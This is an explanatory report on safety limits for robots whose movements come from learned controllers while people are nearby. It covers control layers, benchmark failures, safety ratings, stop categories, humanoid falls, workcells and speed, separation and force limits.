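# Safety limits on learned control of robots that work near people

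## Who moves the robot, and what can be restricted

Robots that work near people include arms on factory benches, wheeled carriers in warehouses and, more recently, two-legged humanoids. Engineers used to write out robots' movements in advance. Many newer robots instead use a learned controller (also called a learned policy), a program that turns sensor readings into movements. Developers train this program on data or by trial and error.

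In early testing, laboratories and companies often forbid a robot to move under its learned controller while people are close. They may put it in a workcell, a fenced or otherwise guarded area where it works without people. They may also slow it down, have a person drive it, or add a separate safety system that can stop it. These limits act on different parts of the machine and its surroundings. For example, new software leaves the motors as strong as they were.

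### From camera image to motor

*Introducing Helix 02* describes how Figure's humanoid robot uses three programs, running at different speeds, to carry out an instruction such as taking some bowls to a counter. The slowest program takes in the scene and the instruction and outputs a goal as numbers. The middle program combines this goal with images from cameras in the head and palms, readings from touch sensors in the fingertips, and the current position of the joints. It outputs a target for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers, 200 times a second. The fastest program runs 1,000 times a second. It turns those targets into commands for the actuators (the motors that move the joints) and keeps the robot upright while it walks.

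Figure's robot uses learned programs at every level of control. Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, that in many other robot arms the learned program only outputs a position for the gripper, and a separate low-level controller moves the arm there.

Developers split control between slow and fast programs because large models trained on images and text can handle many objects and instructions but run slowly, while movement controllers run fast but handle a narrow range of tasks. Figure described this trade-off when it announced an earlier version, *Helix*. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), runs at about six cycles a second on a desktop graphics card, according to Kadam and Parsa. To make up for the slower model, developers use action chunks, which are short series of future movements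 that the model outputs all at once. In the smoother systems, the robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. If a person steps in front of the robot after the model received its last image, the movements already under way do not account for that person. A stop that acts downstream of the model does not have to wait for the next chunk.

### Who or what can take over

A person can replace the learned part by teleoperation, which means driving the robot's movements directly, often from a distance. The person's commands can enter the chain where the learned controller's output would otherwise go. Kadam and Parsa give the example of SONIC, a learned low-level controller for humanoids that accepts commands from a person using virtual-reality equipment or from a learned model. A teleoperated humanoid may therefore still use learned control to balance, so anyone who writes a rule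 against learned control has to specify which layer it covers.

A fixed program can also replace the learned part. A trained worker moves the arm through a task with a teach pendant, a portable control device, and the robot then repeats the stored positions. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its newest robot models, that most robots still run on fixed programs or teleoperation to perform narrow, repetitive sequences.

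Other interventions leave the learned controller running and act on its output. A safety filter is software that checks each proposed movement and alters or blocks the unsafe ones. A safety function, a part of the machine used only to prevent harm, can act directly on the motors or their power supply. If a scanner detects someone at the edge of the robot's area, the safety function stops the arm regardless of the learned controller's output.

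Switching between controllers needs its own safeguards, because two sources of commands could otherwise compete. Under the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a machine whose operating modes need different protective measures must have a selector that locks in each position, or an equivalent that restricts some functions to certain operators. The selected mode overrides every other except the emergency stop. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, accepts access codes in place of the selector if they are equally safe, and says only skilled staff should use the modes for setting up a robot. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, has a related principle called single point of control: when one source starts the robot moving, no other source can override it.

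### How developers make learned controllers

One method is imitation, in which people demonstrate a task, usually by teleoperating the robot, and training adjusts the controller's parameters until its output resembles what the person did. The amount of data varies widely. Kadam and Parsa list a two-armed system that learned each fine skill from 50 demonstrations and a general system, π0, that trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data.

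Another method is reinforcement learning, or trial and error, in which the program tries movements and training makes those that score well more likely. Developers do much of this in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Figure trained its balancing program to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large learned controller that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. The first VLA, RT-2, dates from 2023. Parada reports that by July 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 could control a humanoid's entire body, including its fingers.

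Figure's learned balancing program replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. That much code is hard to check, but an engineer can find the line that produces a given command and the condition that triggers it. The learned program's behaviour comes from ten million parameters, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "slow down near a hand". Testers have to run the controller to find out how it behaves, and their results cover only the situations they tried.

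*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how far behaviour can shift outside those situations. It tested ten models on simulated manipulation tasks, changing one condition at a time. One model, π0, succeeded in 94.2% of the original tasks. Its success fell to 15.8% when the camera was moved and to 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose. A new background lowered it much less, to 78.5%. When the object named in an instruction was changed, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, the models tended to carry out the original task anyway.

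Real robots show the same weakness. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that a robot working with headphones and a stand succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts from camera positions not used in its training. With a training method meant to fix this, it succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts, and in all 30 on a task with a laptop lid.

These figures count unfinished tasks, not injuries, and newer models do better. Still, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a VLA that runs on the robot itself, lists limited ability to generalise to unfamiliar tasks as a known limitation. A high score under familiar conditions is weak evidence of how a robot will move when those conditions change, for example when a person leans into the workspace.

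A robot can also fail near people by doing nothing. In *LEASH* (2026), a study of general-purpose AI models that direct robot arms, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never safely moved a cleaver around a hand or handed someone a small knife. In many of the real trials, the arm never began the task. The two GPT models had rarely declined such tasks in simulation, so the simulated trials predicted the real ones poorly.

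### Hazard, risk and safety functions

Under the European Union's regulation, a hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health. Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. A robot arm swinging a steel part is a hazard even in an empty room, but it poses little risk until somebody can get within reach. A fence makes injury less probable but doesn't remove the hazard. Slowing the arm makes an injury less severe and may give the person time to step back.

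The regulation defines a safety function as one that is meant to eliminate or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Engineers grade the reliability of safety functions on a scale of performance levels from a to e, where e is the most reliable. Robot makers often aim for performance level d (PL d). *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, from heise online, puts the probability of a dangerous failure at PL d between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At the higher rate, a robot running continuously would have one such failure about every 114 years on average, and a fleet of 1,000 would have one about every six weeks. A dangerous failure injures someone only if a person is close enough to be hurt at that moment.

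The level a safety function needs depends on the risk. In the method OSHA sets out, the assessor estimates for each task and hazard how severe the injury could be, how often and how long the worker is exposed, and whether the worker could notice the danger and get away.

PL d describes the safety function, not the learned controller, so a robot with a PL d stop may still reach for the wrong object several times a day. This distinction is easier to miss when a learned model does the stopping. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planning model that sits above the VLA, can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind warned in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that a similar feature in version 1.5 was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A safety rating requires a bound on dangerous failures per hour, which a benchmark score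 does not provide. EU law requires third-party assessment of safety components that use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. A learned controller that only moves the robot is not such a component.

A stop can itself take three forms, which the international standard IEC 60204-1 numbers as stop categories. Universal Robots, in *Stop Categories*, describes them for its robot arms:

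- Category 0 cuts the power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its planned path.
- Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the robot to a controlled stop and keeps the power on, so that the motors hold its position.

Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or develops a fault. It uses category 1 for the emergency stop, which a person presses, and category 2 for the protective stop, which a safety function triggers.

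A dynamically stable robot falls over without power, so cutting the power is a poor way to stop it. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from the US company Agility Robotics, therefore has a category 1 emergency stop. According to heise online, the actuators keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling. *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (Automation World, 2025) lists the same stop alongside a safety controller rated at PL d.

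### Five things to restrict

Most limits on robots near people restrict one or more of the following.

| What the limit covers | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be present | A fence, locked gate or staff rule keeps people out, or admits only trained people | Under European Union law, an interlocked gate must trigger a stop when it opens |
| Which controller may run | A selector or access code allows teleoperation, a script or the learned controller, one at a time | DGUV calls for a switch that locks and comes out in every position |
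| How fast and how hard the robot may move | The robot stays below set limits on speed or force, or slows as people approach | OSHA gives a limit of 250 mm per second while a worker teaches a robot in manual mode |
| Which tasks and places are allowed | Barriers, software limits or a list of approved tasks confine the robot | Digit worked only in defined work zones in July 2025, according to Automation World |
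| Who must watch | A person drives, approves, observes or holds a device that permits motion | OSHA describes a three-position switch that stops the robot if the worker lets go or squeezes hard |

One restriction can sometimes replace another. Universal Robots offers two sets of safety limits, so that an arm can run at full speed behind guards and at reduced settings next to a person. Restrictions can also conflict with other requirements. A rule that someone must watch a robot all day conflicts with the European Union's ergonomic requirement that designers avoid monitoring tasks that need long concentration.

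### Laboratory, trial and commercial use

How strict the limits need to be depends partly on who is near the robot. In a laboratory, they are mostly staff who know the robot and its stop button. The European Union's regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so the limits there come mainly from the laboratory itself and national workplace safety rules.

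Trials involve outsiders as users or onlookers. Google DeepMind supplies On-Device 2 only to selected "trusted testers". The company has evaluated it mainly on standing two-armed robots, and recommends that testers add controllers for collision-free movement and force, and safety functions suited to their hardware. At trade fairs and demonstrations, EU law permits the display of a machine that does not yet comply, provided that a visible sign makes this clear and people are adequately protected during the demonstration.

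The full safety requirements apply to robots in commercial use. The new regulation, which replaces a directive in force since 2009, becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027 (Pilz, *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2023). Robots in commercial use do not necessarily work among people. Automation World reports that by July 2025 Digit had moved more than 300,000 orders for the logistics company GXO, while its makers kept it to defined zones. This is good evidence that Digit can work steadily inside a zone, but hardly any evidence of how it would work beside people.

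### Five views on learned control near people

Developers, safety engineers and regulators differ over which restrictions matter most, and their positions fall into five broad views:

- Learned control should stay off for as long as anyone is within the robot's reach.
- Caps on speed, force and distance should protect people under any controller, learned or not.
- A learned controller may run near people if an independent safety layer can block or stop whatever it puts out.
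- A learned controller may act near people only under supervised control, in which a person drives, approves, watches or can take over the robot.
- Robots should work autonomously among people early on, within limits, because developers cannot learn enough about their behaviour anywhere else.

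## The case for keeping learned control off while people are within reach

On the strictest of the five views, a learned controller should never move a robot while a person is within the robot's reach. An operator can comply by keeping people out while the learned controller runs, or by switching to a script or teleoperation before anyone comes in. The rule applies however well the controller does in tests. Its supporters give four arguments, some of which apply to more kinds of robot than others.

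### Failures that no test covered

A learned controller can fail in situations that its developers never tested, such as the new camera positions described earlier. *One View, One Action* (2026) tested a real robot running π0.5, a successor to π0, on stacking blocks, stacking cups and erasing a mark. The robot succeeded in 26.7% of attempts when the main camera was moved and the wrist camera was left unchanged, and in 30.0% when the arm started from a shifted position. A new method raised these figures to 60.0% and 56.7%. With only five attempts per task and condition, the percentages are rough. Even with the new method, the robot failed about two times in five after changes that would hardly trouble a human worker.

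The size of the drop is also hard to predict. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), π0 completed about 72% of chores such as folding shorts under familiar conditions, and its success rate fell by 13% with unfamiliar objects. ACT, a smaller controller trained by imitation, fell from 48% to 5%.

More testing helps only up to a point. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, notes that the possible combinations of tests outnumber the test methods that anyone could realistically write. People add to the combinations by leaning in, blocking cameras and holding things out. No one has proved that a humanoid that does well in set tests will also do well at work. Success rates also measure average performance. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview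 with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who heads the Italian robot maker Generative Bionics, distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case.

Critics can object that a robot that drops a cup has hurt nobody. Supporters can fairly answer that the testers did not record where the arm went when it failed, so any number of the failures could have involved dangerous movements. This lack of evidence justifies caution until someone measures how often failures are dangerous, but it doesn't show that they often are.

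### No credit without a failure rate

In functional safety engineering, a part counts toward a safety function only if engineers can quantify its dangerous failures. This is fairly simple for a contactor, a heavy switch that cuts power to a motor. Engineers find out how many operations it lasts, estimate what share of its failures would be dangerous, and work out how many of those the system would detect.

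In a Siemens study, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite failure rates for a conventional emergency stop. The part that detects the button press has about one dangerous failure per billion hours, and the controller that processes the signal has about five. Two contactors then cut the power. This design can reach performance level e, the highest grade.

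A learned controller has no comparable figure. Switches wear out at random, but faulty software fails the same way whenever the same conditions recur. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that engineers therefore use stricter development methods the more reliable safety software has to be, rather than measuring random failures. This works less well for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

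When neither method gives the learned controller a safety rating, a cautious assessor has to assume that it could command any movement the motors can make, at any moment. Protection then has to come from a rated part, such as the interlock on a gate. A technical report on machine learning in machinery from the international standards body ISO (2021) covers applications designed to act within specific limits, and excludes those designed to go beyond them with unpredictable effects. A VLA sold for its ability to take on new tasks may well fall outside the report's scope.

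This argument doesn't by itself require an empty room, because a rated scanner that stops the robot would also count as a safeguard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, expressly covers using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. For an arm on a bench, the missing failure rate therefore supports an independent safety layer as much as a fence. The argument requires keeping people out only if no rated part can bring the robot to a safe state, as with robots that have to balance.

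### A robot that can fall has no simple safe state

Cutting the power makes a dynamically stable robot fall. Prather and Keller point out that locking its joints doesn't solve the problem, because the locked pose may itself be unstable. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because machinery standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. A two-legged robot is safe only while its balancing program keeps working.

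The energy of a fall is easy to estimate. Digit 5, Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Suppose that its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, from roughly waist height to just above the floor. The energy released is the mass times the acceleration due to gravity times the drop:

129 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 1,010 joules

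A 10 kg weight dropped from a little over 10 m would land with the same energy. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. The share of this energy that reaches a person underneath depends on which part of the robot lands on them and whether the robot braces or crumples.

A standing robot has this potential energy even when it isn't moving. Its kinetic energy is about 65 joules when it walks at 1 m/s, and about 4 joules at OSHA's manual-mode limit of 250 mm per second. Slowing a humanoid down may make it less likely to fall, but if it does fall, it will hit about as hard.

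There is little data on how often robots fall on people. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collected 126 events involving humanoids and sorted them into 12 kinds of accident. The most common was a fall onto a person (18 cases), followed by a blow from an arm or torso (15). The events came from 48 research papers, 15 industrial demonstration reports and 63 online videos, not from injury records, so the counts reflect what authors and camera operators noticed more than how often such accidents happen.

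Wen's timings may be more useful. In about 73% of the accidents, two or more warning signs overlapped within a window of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. In the typical fall, about 1.2 seconds passed between the foot's first small slip and the body's sideways lurch, so a person standing next to the robot would have very little time to notice and step away.

Developers are trying to make falls less violent. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a learned controller that takes over during a fall and lowered the peak contact force by 68.3% over more than 5,000 falling scenarios. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) compares real falls by the PM01 humanoid with and without padding. Padding reduced the area of the robot's surface under very high pressure (above 10 megapascals) from 674.8 to 142.6 square centimetres.

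Both studies measured the robot's impact with the ground and dealt mainly with damage to the robot. A fall that leaves the robot undamaged can still injure a person. SafeFall's robot turns and stretches out an arm to protect its head and hands, which could increase the danger to anyone beside it.

Other makers have changed the robot's body to deal with falls. Mint reports that David Reger, the founder of Neura Robotics, says the company's 80 kg humanoid will collapse onto itself if it can't recover its balance. Dexmate mounts the arms on a wheeled base with the battery low down so that the robot does not fall. If this design does prevent falls, the case for keeping people away from Dexmate's robots depends on the other three arguments.

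For legged robots, the danger of falling also limits how an operator can comply with the rule. According to NVIDIA, developers used billions of simulated steps to train the program that keeps Digit balanced. If an operator switched off all learned control when a visitor came in, the robot would fall. The operator can switch off the learned program that chooses what the hands do, but can keep people away from all learned control only by keeping them away from the robot.

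### People who have not agreed to the risk

The last argument is that learned control can expose people to a risk they haven't agreed to, and it applies whatever the size of the risk. Someone who walks past the robot, unlike a participant in a study, has no chance to hear about the risk and refuse it.

In the United States, the federal rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, require an ethics board to review a study before it starts. The board checks that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. Researchers must tell participants about the foreseeable risks and let them leave at any time without penalty. If the risks are more than minimal, meaning greater than those of daily life or routine examinations, researchers must also explain whether injured participants will get treatment or compensation.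 A study in which a heavy humanoid moves beside a participant under an experimental controller would be hard to class as minimal risk.

Research consent rules protect the people being studied. A cleaner who crosses the room is usually not one of them, so the laboratory's own safety rules have to protect that person. These rules vary between universities but typically require a risk assessment, training for anyone who operates the robot, and an emergency stop within reach. A cleaner has not had this training, so the simplest precaution is to keep the room closed while the robot runs.

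Agility Robotics began as a small university research team. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the team ran experiments "far away from the general public", and safety was far from a priority because the team built the robots for its own use. The people at risk were largely those who had chosen to build the robots. That may excuse their relaxed attitude to safety, but it wouldn't if visitors had been present.

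Technical limits on contact don't fill this gap either. Prather and Keller explain that the force limits for collaborative robots apply to people deliberately working with the robot and generally don't cover chance contact with bystanders. They also cite an ISO report on robots in public places, which introduces a minimum "shy distance" from bystanders who are "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected, and untrained".

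Cars and lifts also expose people to risks they never agreed to, but they have to meet public rules, and long experience has shown roughly how dangerous they are. Once the same is true of a robot, using it near people is no longer an experiment, and the argument about consent no longer applies. Until then, the argument is a good reason to keep visitors out, but a weaker reason to keep out engineers who understand the robot and have agreed to stand next to it, although a junior employee may not feel free to refuse.

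### How developers keep people and learned control apart

In factories, the usual method is a fence. Ding and colleagues built a variant for a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, which picked up and put down a one-inch cube in a space of 3 m by 1.5 m. A conveyor closed off most of the edge. Across the open side ran a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything passing through. The stop works as follows:

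1. A person or the robot breaks a beam, or someone presses the emergency stop.
2. A safety controller outside the robot receives the signal and sends a stop command by radio.
3. Software on the robot passes the command to the balancing program, which brings the robot to a standstill on its feet.
4. The robot stays there until an operator clears the area and confirms a restart.

The robot also stands still if the radio link fails. The equipment outside the robot is of a type that can reach performance level e. The steps on board run on an ordinary computer and depend on the balancing program, so they have no established failure rate and therefore no performance level. The researchers also fitted a laser scanner that stops the robot in front of obstacles, but left it out of the safety argument for the same reason.

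The cell's detection of a person is therefore certified, but its stop is not. Its size is also a problem, because in a space 1.5 m deep a robot is never more than 75 cm from an edge, and a humanoid of almost any height could fall across one. Prather and Keller suggest, only as an illustration, a region around the robot with a radius equal to its height, reshaped according to how the robot is moving. If someone entered that region, the robot would keep both feet on the ground and hardly move.

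Laboratories can use simpler methods, such as clearing the room and starting the robot from outside. Staff can also tether a legged robot to a gantry, an overhead frame with a slack line that takes the robot's weight if it falls. The robot's arms can still hit anyone within reach.

A laboratory can also allow only scripted movements while people are in the room and enable the learned controller after they leave. Scripted movements are predictable, but they can still injure people. Factories fenced off industrial arms long before the arms had learned controllers, because a scripted arm will swing through its stored path whether or not someone is standing there. The laboratory therefore still needs slow speeds or a guard to protect people.

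### Digit up to its fourth generation

Digit is the best-documented case of a humanoid that has worked for customers behind barriers. Agility Robotics says every Digit it has deployed has worked in a workcell because of the risks from the robot's movement and balance.

Agility added protection in stages. By the third generation, Digit's only safety function was an emergency stop that a person could press remotely. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new danger because the robot fell if it had trouble communicating with the controller. Next, Agility put a safety controller on board, which can intervene if the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision. It also added a handheld control for the customer's staff and the controlled stop described earlier, which now also covers a lost connection. Agility judged that these measures still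 did not guarantee the safety of people around Digit, so it kept the barriers.

Digit has done a narrow range of work behind barriers. Agility Robotics tested the robot at Amazon in 2023 and says the experience taught it a great deal about industrial safety requirements. *Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit robot is working hard* (Goldman, 2024) describes work at a Spanx factory as Digit's first real job. The fourth generation became known for stacking plastic bins. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says that two robots usually work together and that each charges itself for ten minutes after every 50 minutes of work. The robots therefore do not need constant supervision.

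By September 2026, Agility's robots were operating in nine customer facilities, including sites of Schaeffler, GXO and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company, and had logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Agility Robotics also reports, in *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work*, that an OSHA-recognised test laboratory approved its Digit robot on a customer's production line. All deployed units have worked behind barriers, so both the hours and the approval apply to a robot kept away from people.

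Johnson's reasons match two of the arguments above. Johnson told McKinsey that AI can hallucinate and that a humanoid "this big and heavy" must not act on a wrong answer. Digit did not yet rely entirely on AI. Johnson also said that every humanoid currently has to work inside a cell. This was true of Agility's own robots but not of the whole industry, since other makers have shown humanoids walking among visitors at trade fairs. Agility says that companies whose robots bump into or strike people in demonstrations have not prioritised safety. It competes with these companies and gains from a reputation for caution, but barriers make its own product harder to sell. Its decision to keep the barriers for years is therefore better evidence of a real concern than its criticism of others.

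Agility now wants its robots to work outside the workcell. In September 2026 it announced Digit 5 as a robot that can work near people without barriers, using a separate safety controller. Early customers should get it in the first half of 2027, so it has no track record near people yet.

### Where fencing falls short

A fence protects people only while they stay outside it, and someone sometimes has to go in to fetch a dropped bin or repair the robot. An interlocked gate stops the robot when it opens, but a stopped humanoid is still standing and could fall and hurt someone. Workers would be safer if the robot sat down or hung from a gantry before the gate opened. Stopping and restarting also carry risks, and Wen attributes 6 of the 126 events to mishaps at those moments.

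The fence also has to suit the robot's height and weight. Johnson describes the barriers around the cells as about waist high. The fourth-generation Digit is about 1.75 m tall and weighs about 73 kg, so if it toppled towards a low barrier from less than a metre away, it could land partly on the other side. If it dropped as far as assumed for Digit 5, the fall would release about 570 joules. A waist-high barrier shows people where not to walk, but it contains a fall only if it is strong enough or far enough from the robot.

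Barriers also take up space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that a warehouse can't have 150 robots if each one needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If these figures are in feet, the enclosures alone would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

A robot can't hand a tool to a worker, carry one end of a table or help an elderly person out of bed if people must stay out of its reach. Other jobs need no contact but require robots and people to share a floor. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, gives the examples of walking down aisles where people are working and pausing while a worker changes a pallet. Prather and Keller list complete separation as an option while standards for humanoids are still in draft, but warn that it would severely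 limit what the robots can do. They recommend that developers continue to gain experience with humanoids around people.

Some makers also think the danger is overstated. Those that spoke to Mint knew of no case of a humanoid seriously injuring or killing anyone. This is weak evidence for removing fences, since humanoids are only starting to enter workplaces and Digit, one of the most widely used, has worked behind barriers. Brad Porter of Cobot argues that the risks need to be kept in perspective. Cobot's robots have wheels, move at walking pace and have a limited grip, which is a good reason to treat such robots differently from a 129 kg machine on two legs.

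Supporters of exclusion can accept most of these points. They reply that the restriction is meant to be temporary, and that it rules out the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm. Agility Robotics describes a sequence that starts in factories, moves to areas such as hospital storerooms where only trained employees work, and reaches shops and homes last. Each step requires more advanced safety technology and stronger evidence than the one before.

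This order is reasonable, and it puts the least prepared people last. But work behind a fence mainly shows how often the robot falls, which parts wear out, and whether the stop works. It provides very little evidence of how the robot responds when a person reaches across it or trips in front of it. Developers who follow the rule strictly will have to get that evidence another way, for example from simulations or tests with dummies, before they let the first person in.

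## The case for capping speed, force and distance under any controller

A robot that is too slow, light and weak to injure anyone is safe whatever controls it. Supporters of caps therefore limit what the robot's body can do and how fast it may move near people, whether it is run by a learned controller, a script or a remote operator. They do not have to predict the learned controller's mistakes as long as the worst of them would do little harm.

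Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, express this idea as an inequality:

p × d ≤ D

Expected damage is acceptable if p × d ≤ D, where p is the probability that the robot breaks a safety rule, d is the most damage it can do when that happens, and D is the expected damage that its developers will accept. Developers test a learned controller to try to show that p is small, whereas capping the robot's speed, force and distance makes d small. If d is no larger than D, the inequality holds even for a robot that breaks the rule every time. Caps therefore suit learned controllers, whose failure rates nobody can reliably estimate.

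Engineers can limit the harm a robot does in two main ways. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below set limits. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, describes both methods for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. In 2025 most of it moved into ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formula for separation distance is now in a binding annex and the contact limits are in an advisory one. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), so work on it began well before the first VLA.

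### The 250 mm/s rule

A simpler cap, decades older, limits a robot's speed while a worker teaches it with a pendant. The worker often has to stand within its reach, where a programming mistake can make the robot move unexpectedly. OSHA therefore wants every part of the robot to move at 250 mm per second or less, to make contact less likely and injuries less severe. The US robot standard of 1986 already included this figure (OSHA, 1987).

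The main benefit of a low speed limit is that it gives the worker more time to react. If the worker needs half a second to release the enabling switch, the arm travels 12.5 cm at 250 mm/s, compared with 50 cm at 1 m/s. The 2025 standard keeps 250 mm/s as its upper limit for "reduced speed". It also allows a faster manual mode, but only for checking programs and only with a three-position enabling device.

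*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the final draft of the standard treated any contact below 0.25 m/s in reduced-speed mode as safe. The contact formula gives lower speed limits for some parts of the body, as the calculations below show.

### Stopping before a person arrives

For speed and separation monitoring, engineers calculate the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot:

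S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) and *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) explain the terms:

- S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or other body part can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
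- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, engineers use 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. Suppose the robot is moving towards the person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.3 seconds. Suppose the last three terms add up to 0.2 m.

- Person: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
- Robot before braking: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
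- Robot while braking: 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 m
- Allowances: 0.20 m

The total is about 1.1 m, and the person's movement accounts for more than half of it. At 2 m/s with the same brakes, the robot would need about 2.1 m.

Each extra tenth of a second before braking adds 26 cm to the distance the robot must keep from a person. A learned model that runs at six cycles a second can take 0.17 seconds just to receive a new image, which would add as much as 43 cm unless a separate scanner stopped the robot.

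Engineers can also rearrange the formula to find how fast the robot may move at a given distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives this version for a robot that decelerates at a constant rate. In the example, the robot may move towards the person at 1 m/s from 1.1 m away and at about 0.5 m/s from 0.7 m away, and it must have stopped by the time it is 0.36 m away.

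Installations often use a simpler rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a horizontal laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at its normal speed while both fields are empty, slows proportionally as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field.

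A calculated separation distance is accurate only if the stopping data are accurate. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the example of a robot with a fast sensor on its surface that moves at 5 m/s and stops within 0.1 seconds and 5 cm. The resulting separation is 0.236 m before most of the allowances. But a robot that slows evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm, so the true separation would be about 0.44 m. OSHA recommends checking a robot's stopping performance and safety distances both before and after installation.

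### Making contact harmless

Some jobs put people and robots too close together for the robot to stop every time. Power and force limiting then sets a speed at which a collision should stay below the limit for the body part involved. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive this speed from a simple model in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the flesh between them is a spring:

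1. The robot arrives at speed v and begins to compress the flesh.
2. The robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. The flesh is now at its most compressed.
3. The kinetic energy lost by this point, ½μv², is stored in the spring.
4. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

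v = F ÷ √(μk)

F is the force limit and μ is the reduced mass, which equals the robot's mass times the body part's mass, divided by their sum. The reduced mass is always smaller than either mass. For the robot, the specification uses an effective mass equal to the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) prints the limits that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. Zanella and colleagues report that they passed unchanged into the 2025 standard. These are some of them:

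| Body region | Force when clamped | Force in a brief impact | Pressure when clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Neck | 150 N | 300 N | 140–210 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² |

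An impact that lasts less than half a second may reach twice the force and pressure limits for clamping, except on the head and face, where the clamping limits still apply. A robot has to meet both limits, so a contact with low force still fails if the pressure is too high. Although there are limits for the head, DGUV wants the layout of the workplace to rule out contact with it, even if people misuse the robot in foreseeable ways, and says that the eyes and larynx must never be points of contact.

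Take the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg. ISO/TS 15066 gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, and a chest 40 kg and 25,000 N/m. For a brief impact:

- Hand: μ = 0.54 kg, so v = 280 ÷ √(0.54 × 75,000) ≈ 1.4 m/s
- Chest: μ = 4.84 kg, so v = 280 ÷ √(4.84 × 25,000) ≈ 0.8 m/s

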